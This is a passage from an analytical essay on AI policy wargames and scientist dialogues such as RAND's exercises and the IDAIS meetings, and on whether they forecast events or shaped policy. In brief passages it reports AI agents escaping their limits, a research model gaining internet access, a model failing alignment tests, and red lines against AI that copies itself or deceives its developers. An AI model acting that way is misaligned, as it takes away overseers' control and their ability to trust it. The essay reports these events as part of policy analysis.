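Attacks by people using AI also increased. In December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise too, but that the agency described the attacks as faster and cheaper rather than new, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. That assessment supports the players' plainest recommendation,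 to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure whoever the attacker might be. Security experts were already recommending this before RAND held the exercise.

RAND's best finding, about attribution, remains untested because, as far as the public record shows, none of these incidents forced a president to choose between confronting China and asking for its help. The players' wish for a back channel to Beijing matches events more closely. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This match is more interesting than one with the cyberattack, because the channel was the players' idea and not part of the scenario. But governments have been setting up crisis hotlines since the Cold War, so a group that had never heard of AGI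 might have proposed one.

The games did less well at anticipating restraint by companies. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also shelved a model planned for release in October that fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Robot Insurgency had no company team that could have made such a decision. Intelligence Rising did, and some of its games included a pause before anyone reached the top of the technology tree. But a reader who took the facilitators' best-known result as a general forecast that companies would never hold back a finished system on safety grounds would have been surprised.

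The result concerned only radically transformative AI, which OpenAI's shelved model may not have been, so events so far can neither confirm nor refute it. A company that behaves well with a model worth a few months' revenue might still behave badly with one that could win the race. The game is also limited because two or three people usually play a whole company, so there is no safety chief to argue with the head of products. Giving those jobs to separate players, each with the power to delay a release, might produce different results.

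*AI 2027* came closer on this point. In it, OpenBrain keeps a powerful model inside the company instead of releasing it, and the two endings depend on whether the company slows down. Either choice would match one of the endings, so the forecast deserves credit for identifying the decision but not for predicting which way it would go.

Even the good matches are weak evidence about games, because in most of them the scenario's author chose the event before anyone played. Smith and colleagues picked AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control because people already regularly discussed them as major risks. Suppose that a team with real insight into AI would include an AI-enabled cyberattack in its scenarios nine times out of ten, and a team that merely followed the news would include one eight times out of ten. Someone who thought the two kinds of team equally likely, and then saw the attack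 occur, should raise the probability that the team had insight from 50 per cent to only 53.

Using several scenarios makes a match even more likely. RAND had used nine by October 2025. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of resembling something in the following year's news, the chance of at least one match would be 61 per cent. Describing the scenarios loosely raises the chance further, because "AI agents misbehave" covers far more possible events than an attack on the robots and water plants of Los Angeles. Comparing the players' decisions with what officials did when they faced the same choice would be a better test, provided that researchers recorded the players' decisions before the event.

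## How games and convenings build a policy community

A game can influence policy even if it predicts nothing, because it introduces people who may later advise the same government. An official who meets an engineer at an exercise may call the engineer two years later about a different problem. Political scientists studied such networks well before anyone held an AGI exercise, and their methods help show what the AI games and dialogues have achieved.

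### What makes a network an epistemic community

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gave the standard definition of an epistemic community in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*. He defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. In AI, members might want to protect the public from dangerous systems, believe that competition makes companies rush their tests, accept the same test results as evidence, and work for compulsory testing.

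Haas uses the first two of these features to tell such communities from other groups:

| | Members share causal beliefs | Members do not share causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Members share values** | Epistemic community | Interest group or social movement |
| **Members do not share values** | Discipline or profession | Legislators and government agencies |

The difference between an epistemic community and an interest group matters most when new findings undermine the group's causal beliefs. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate in that case, whereas an interest group would carry on.

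The people who attend AI exercises do not clearly pass this test. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage both want stability, but they disagree about whether a faster race would bring it. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead. People in the field share worries more than theories, which makes them closer to a social movement. Smaller groups, such as scientists who repeatedly sign joint statements about the same dangers, come closer to Haas's definition.

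Haas thinks governments turn to such experts when they are uncertain, often after a crisis has shown that their usual methods don't work. If RAND is right that crises will drive American policy on AGI, a network with its advice ready could have a lot of influence. But Haas notes that politicians sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, and to have someone to blame if it fails. A record of meetings with ministers is therefore weak evidence of influence.

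### The arms controllers

The closest precedent is nuclear arms control. Emanuel Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that a community of American experts played a key role in creating the shared understanding behind arms control. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to base their expectations on theories and models, which the experts supplied. Governments trying to understand an AGI crisis are in much the same position.

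The community formed in the late 1950s, when strategists from RAND began to meet physicists, lawyers and political scientists from Harvard and MIT. They held a joint seminar and, in 1960, a summer study. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin drew on the summer's discussions for their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that enemies who had no intention of disarming could still cooperate to make war less likely. The group also came to believe that missile defences could be dangerous. A country that could shoot down most of its rival's missiles might be tempted to strike first, and the rival would build more missiles to compensate.

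Members of the group soon had government jobs. Jerome Wiesner of MIT became President Kennedy's science adviser, and John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor, went to the Pentagon. Others explained their ideas to Soviet scientists, particularly at the Pugwash conferences, which had begun in 1957. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defence, and the Soviet participants rejected their argument. Three years later, Robert McNamara made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who still thought defending one's own people was obviously moral. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

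This case is persuasive because few governments would have concluded by themselves that protecting their cities was dangerous. That makes the idea fairly easy to trace from a seminar to a treaty. But missile defences were also expensive and unreliable, and Moscow had reason to fear that the Americans would build better ones, so the two governments might have signed a similar treaty without the scientists. Soviet records that showed officials using the scientists' argument among themselves would be much better evidence that the scientists mattered than the order of events.

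Researchers also tend to choose successes. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most studies of such communities focus narrowly on scientists and a single case. One less successful case is a similar network of scientists and strategists that supported joint American and Russian nuclear security programmes in the 1990s. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of that network, acknowledges that many of the programmes eventually faltered. Haas himself thinks the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve.

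Some people who work on AI have read Adler's history as advice. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends the article and describes the arms controllers as "in many ways similar to the EA community". Any resemblance between today's AI researchers and the arms controllers may therefore be partly deliberate.

### Five ways a meeting can lead to influence

Haas describes the method for showing a community's influence as straightforward but painstaking. A researcher has to identify the community's members and their beliefs, trace what they did, find a credible alternative that governments rejected because of them, and consider other explanations. It also helps to compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not. Games and convenings could help build a policy community in at least five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

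A meeting can give people from different professions a shared vocabulary. The phrase "arms control" gave officials a name for cooperation with an enemy that stopped short of disarmament, and "loss of control" may be doing something similar for AI. A researcher could test whether exercises spread the phrase by comparing when officials who attended one began to use it with when colleagues in the same office who did not attend did. Using the same phrase would not show that they agreed about anything, since the players in Two Moonshots all said "AGI" but meant different things by it.

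It is easier to measure whether participants got to know people at other institutions. Organisers could ask them, before the event and again a year later, whom they would call if someone stole a model's weights. CISA's first exercise on AI incidents produced contacts of this kind, though a record of calls would be better evidence than a list of names.

Recruitment is also publicly visible, because people list their jobs. But organisers tend to invite ambitious people who already work on the subject, and many of them would have ended up working in government anyway. A fair test would compare the careers of attendees with those of people who were invited but couldn't come.

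A community can also keep proposals ready until somebody wants them. Washington began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam in 1965 partly because the sceptics had no alternative plan. The best evidence that a law drew on a workshop's proposal is a distinctive phrase or number that appears first in a workshop paper, then in an official's draft, and finally in the law. A general idea, such as testing models before release, can't be traced to one workshop because dozens of groups have suggested it.

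Finally, members can become the experts whom officials consult. Witness lists from legislative hearings are a rough measure of this. A more revealing measure is whether officials keep consulting the same experts after their advice has turned out badly, since that would mean the experts' standing no longer depends on what they know.

### The Oxford workshop of 2017

In February 2017, Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin of CSER in Cambridge chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford on how criminals, terrorists and hostile governments might misuse AI. A year later, they and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which looked about five years ahead. It covered attacks on computers, attacks in the physical world, and political uses such as automated propaganda. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers,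 and that researchers consider misuse before publishing their work.

The list of authors is good evidence of how people met and were recruited, because readers can trace what those people did next. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, later helped found Anthropic. Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018, and Allan Dafoe later moved to Google DeepMind. Gregory Allen went to the Pentagon's AI centre. Five months after the workshop, Avin and another co-author, Michael Page, helped run the role-play that eventually became Intelligence Rising.

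The workshop did not necessarily cause any of this. Amodei and Clark already worked together, and a workshop that invites rising people in a growing field will have successful alumni even if it does nothing for their careers. The workshop may have helped most by linking professions, since the authors included security specialists and an expert on autonomous weapons as well as AI researchers.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing concern about malicious uses. This is the clearest case in which the workshop may have influenced a decision. The 2018 report had suggested that researchers experiment with less open ways of publishing, and two of its authors were working on policy at OpenAI by then. But in a January 2016 email, which OpenAI made public years later, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had already written that the company should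 become less open as it got closer to building AI. The workshop may therefore have supplied the reasons and the procedure for something OpenAI was already inclined to do. OpenAI's internal discussions of GPT-2, if the company released them, would show whether the workshop had more influence than that.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the nearest AI equivalent to the Pugwash conferences. Four computer scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants are mostly Chinese and Western scientists, with some governance experts and company executives. Each meeting ends with a joint statement.

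The first was at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on the eve of Britain's AI Safety Summit. Its statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces, warned that AI systems might escape human control altogether. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, so it is possible to count how many came back:

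| Meeting | Main subject of the statement | Signatories | Had signed an earlier statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Global coordination on safety research and governance | 19 | – |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, such as a ban on AI that copies itself autonomously | 24 | 11 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees and ways to verify them | 31 | 16 |
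| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers | 32 | 21 |

Returning signatories made up 46 per cent of the Beijing list and 66 per cent of the Shanghai list. Six people signed all four statements: Bengio, Russell, Yao, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the heads of two AI safety organisations, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum, which hosts the dialogues. A stable core lets people build trust and continue earlier discussions, but it also means that the fourth statement adds little independent support to the first.

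The proposals also build on each other. The Venice statement, printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines like those agreed in Beijing. It also suggests that countries could deny market access to anyone who ignores global standards. A government that had to act in a hurry could adopt ready proposals like these.

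Haas advises researchers to look for names that recur on delegation lists and among the people who draft background reports. Many IDAIS names do, so the network clearly exists, and governments ask its members for advice. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the governments at Britain's 2023 summit mandated that series of reports, and 29 countries nominated representatives to its advisory panel. Bengio chairs the report, and its author list includes Russell, Yao and Zhang. At least three IDAIS signatories also appear among the participants in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). Three more helped to write *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief, with Duncan Cass-Beggs, who co-wrote the report on the Ottawa workshop.

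The fifth and latest session took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The full statement, published by Tsinghua AIR (2026), the institute Zhang founded, puts less emphasis on AI escaping control and more on people misusing it. The signatories expected that within a year, groups with very little capacity of their own would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They wanted a legal compact, rather than voluntary promises, under which dangerous capabilities would trigger testing and delayed release. They also asked countries to share warnings of AI-enabled attacks and to require companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

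The change of emphasis is politically shrewd because Washington and Beijing can both see themselves as potential victims of terrorists and criminals, and neither has to admit that its own companies are building something dangerous. The signatories' forecast is also specific enough to be proved wrong. It has until April 2027 to come true, and in November Britain's cyber agency still saw AI-assisted attacks as no different in kind from earlier ones.

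### Did the dialogues lead to official agreements?

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing. In November 2024, ten weeks after the Venice meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States announced an AI dialogue and incident channel in September 2026, five months after the London meeting.

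IDAIS meets so often that the timing of the official steps is weak evidence of its influence. Between the first meeting and the end of November 2026, about 76 per cent of days fell within six months after an IDAIS session. Three official steps on randomly chosen dates would all have fallen within such a period about 45 per cent of the time. Counting other unofficial talks would raise that figure. For example, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and security in 2019, and the Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had quietly met Chinese experts in Geneva the year before.

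The content of the governments' agreement is more informative than its timing. The red lines from Beijing concerned AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The presidents' 2024 agreement was about nuclear command, and the United States had already adopted that position for itself in 2022, before IDAIS existed. The Brookings and Tsinghua talks are a likelier influence because they dealt with military uses of AI, but no public document shows that either president's staff took the idea from them. One of the talks' leaders, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, later signed three of the IDAIS statements.

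The 2026 announcement is a closer match to the scientists' proposals. The Venice statement called for emergency agreements between countries, and the London statement for arrangements to share information about attacks. IDAIS also reports that the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials in 2024 and 2025, and that the officials were enthusiastic in 2024. This is the organisers' own account, and officials can express polite enthusiasm without committing to anything.

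There are other plausible causes. OpenAI's agents had misbehaved repeatedly in May and June, and in July Xi publicly warned that AI might escape human control, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. MIRI, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, chose statements that support cooperation, so the collection is not a balanced sample of Chinese policy. But it dates China's willingness to discuss global AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the first IDAIS meeting, so the meetings cannot have caused it.

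The experts had not brought the two governments' public positions together by that summer either. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part in the United Nations' July dialogue on AI only at working level, and that its remarks emphasised adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

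The dialogues probably made the official talks easier, because each side could consult people who already knew the other's terms and objections. Showing that the dialogues did more would require evidence such as a briefing note in which an official borrows a proposal from an IDAIS statement, or testimony from negotiators on both sides. Such evidence may take decades to appear, as it did for the Cold War games.

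### Who gets invited and who pays

RAND found some of the players for its Day After AGI exercises by asking invitees whom else to invite. This works well for building a community because people recommend colleagues they trust, who are then likely to stay in touch. To include sceptics as well, an organiser could reserve three of 12 places for people no previous participant had recommended, and perhaps ask an agency with no interest in AGI to choose them.

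Funding can narrow the group before anyone is invited. Smith and colleagues list eight sources of gifts that supported their work, including Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Open Philanthropy was set up to advise them, so the money from both comes largely from one fortune. Tallinn, who helped to create Skype, also co-founded CSER, the Cambridge centre that co-organised the Oxford workshop and developed Intelligence Rising. Readers should know that RAND and CSER share a backer if the two reach similar conclusions. Both Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021.

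The best-known criticism of this network came from Brendan Bordelon's reporting for Politico in 2023. In October he reported that Open Philanthropy funded AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told him that the network shifted attention from present harms, such as biased systems, to speculative catastrophes, and that the rules it favoured might protect the leading AI companies from competition. In December he reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and that RAND staff had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, including the reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful models.

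Later critics have repeated the complaint about competition but dropped much of the concern about bias. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. He was responding to an essay by Clark, who co-wrote the 2018 report.

RAND replies that donors do not influence its findings. It screens projects for conflicts of interest, has colleagues review reports, and discloses who paid, which lets outsiders examine donor influence. There is no public evidence that a donor has changed a RAND finding. But the reply does not address how subjects are chosen. If donors pay for ten exercises on rogue AI and none on errors in welfare systems, all ten reports can be honest and officials will still hear far more about rogue AI. RAND could address this by publishing the topics its researchers proposed but could not get funded.

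The critics' argument is incomplete too, because a warning can be true whoever paid for it, and OpenAI's agents did escape their limits in 2026. Congress has few technical experts of its own, so if philanthropists stopped paying for fellows and exercises, AI companies might well do it instead, and they have a more direct interest in the result. Government funders would be less partial in some ways, though an agency that sponsors a game may want it to support a bigger budget.

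The executive order is still the clearest reported case of an AI policy network turning proposals into policy, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The arms controllers did better partly because Congress created an agency for their subject in 1961, which lasted until 1999. This fits Haas's view that experts keep their influence by gaining positions within institutions. A network that depends on friendly officials in one administration can lose most of its influence in an election.

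### Do the games teach officials to expect a race?

Many of the exercises start from a contest between the United States and China. In Two Moonshots, China begins a crash programme, and in Intelligence Rising the teams usually split into two national blocs. The organisers mostly hope players will learn how dangerous a race would be, but players could also conclude that a race is inevitable and that it would be foolish to lose.

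Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this problem in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talk of a race is itself dangerous because it can encourage one and make cooperation harder. They were part of the network themselves. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the report on malicious uses and later signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai.

A simple model shows how the two lessons can pull against each other. Suppose an American official scores the possible outcomes like this, with invented numbers:

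| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **US races** | 3 | 2 |

The official's best choice depends on what she expects China to do, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. An official who starts at 70 per cent would hold back, but she would race if a game lowered her estimate to 60 per cent.

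Suppose the game also convinces her that a race between two countries would be worse than she had thought, so she lowers its score from 2 to 1. Racing is then worth 2*p* + 1, and holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-half. At 60 per cent she would hold back after all. But if the game had lowered her estimate to 40 per cent, she would race despite understanding the danger better. A game can therefore teach players the dangers of a race and still make one more likely.

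Nobody has published the data needed to tell which effect is larger. Intelligence Rising's organisers survey players before and after the game, so they may already have some of it. They would need to report how likely players thought China was to keep an agreement, how bad players thought an uncontrolled race would be, and what players would advise a president to do. The organisers should ask again several months later, when the excitement has worn off.

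The players who represent Beijing in these games are often Europeans or Americans, who may act out what their colleagues already expect of China. Veterans of the unofficial dialogues have spent days arguing with Chinese scientists and former officials. Organisers could ask some of them to play the Chinese team, or to brief it beforehand, and see whether the other players still come away expecting a race.
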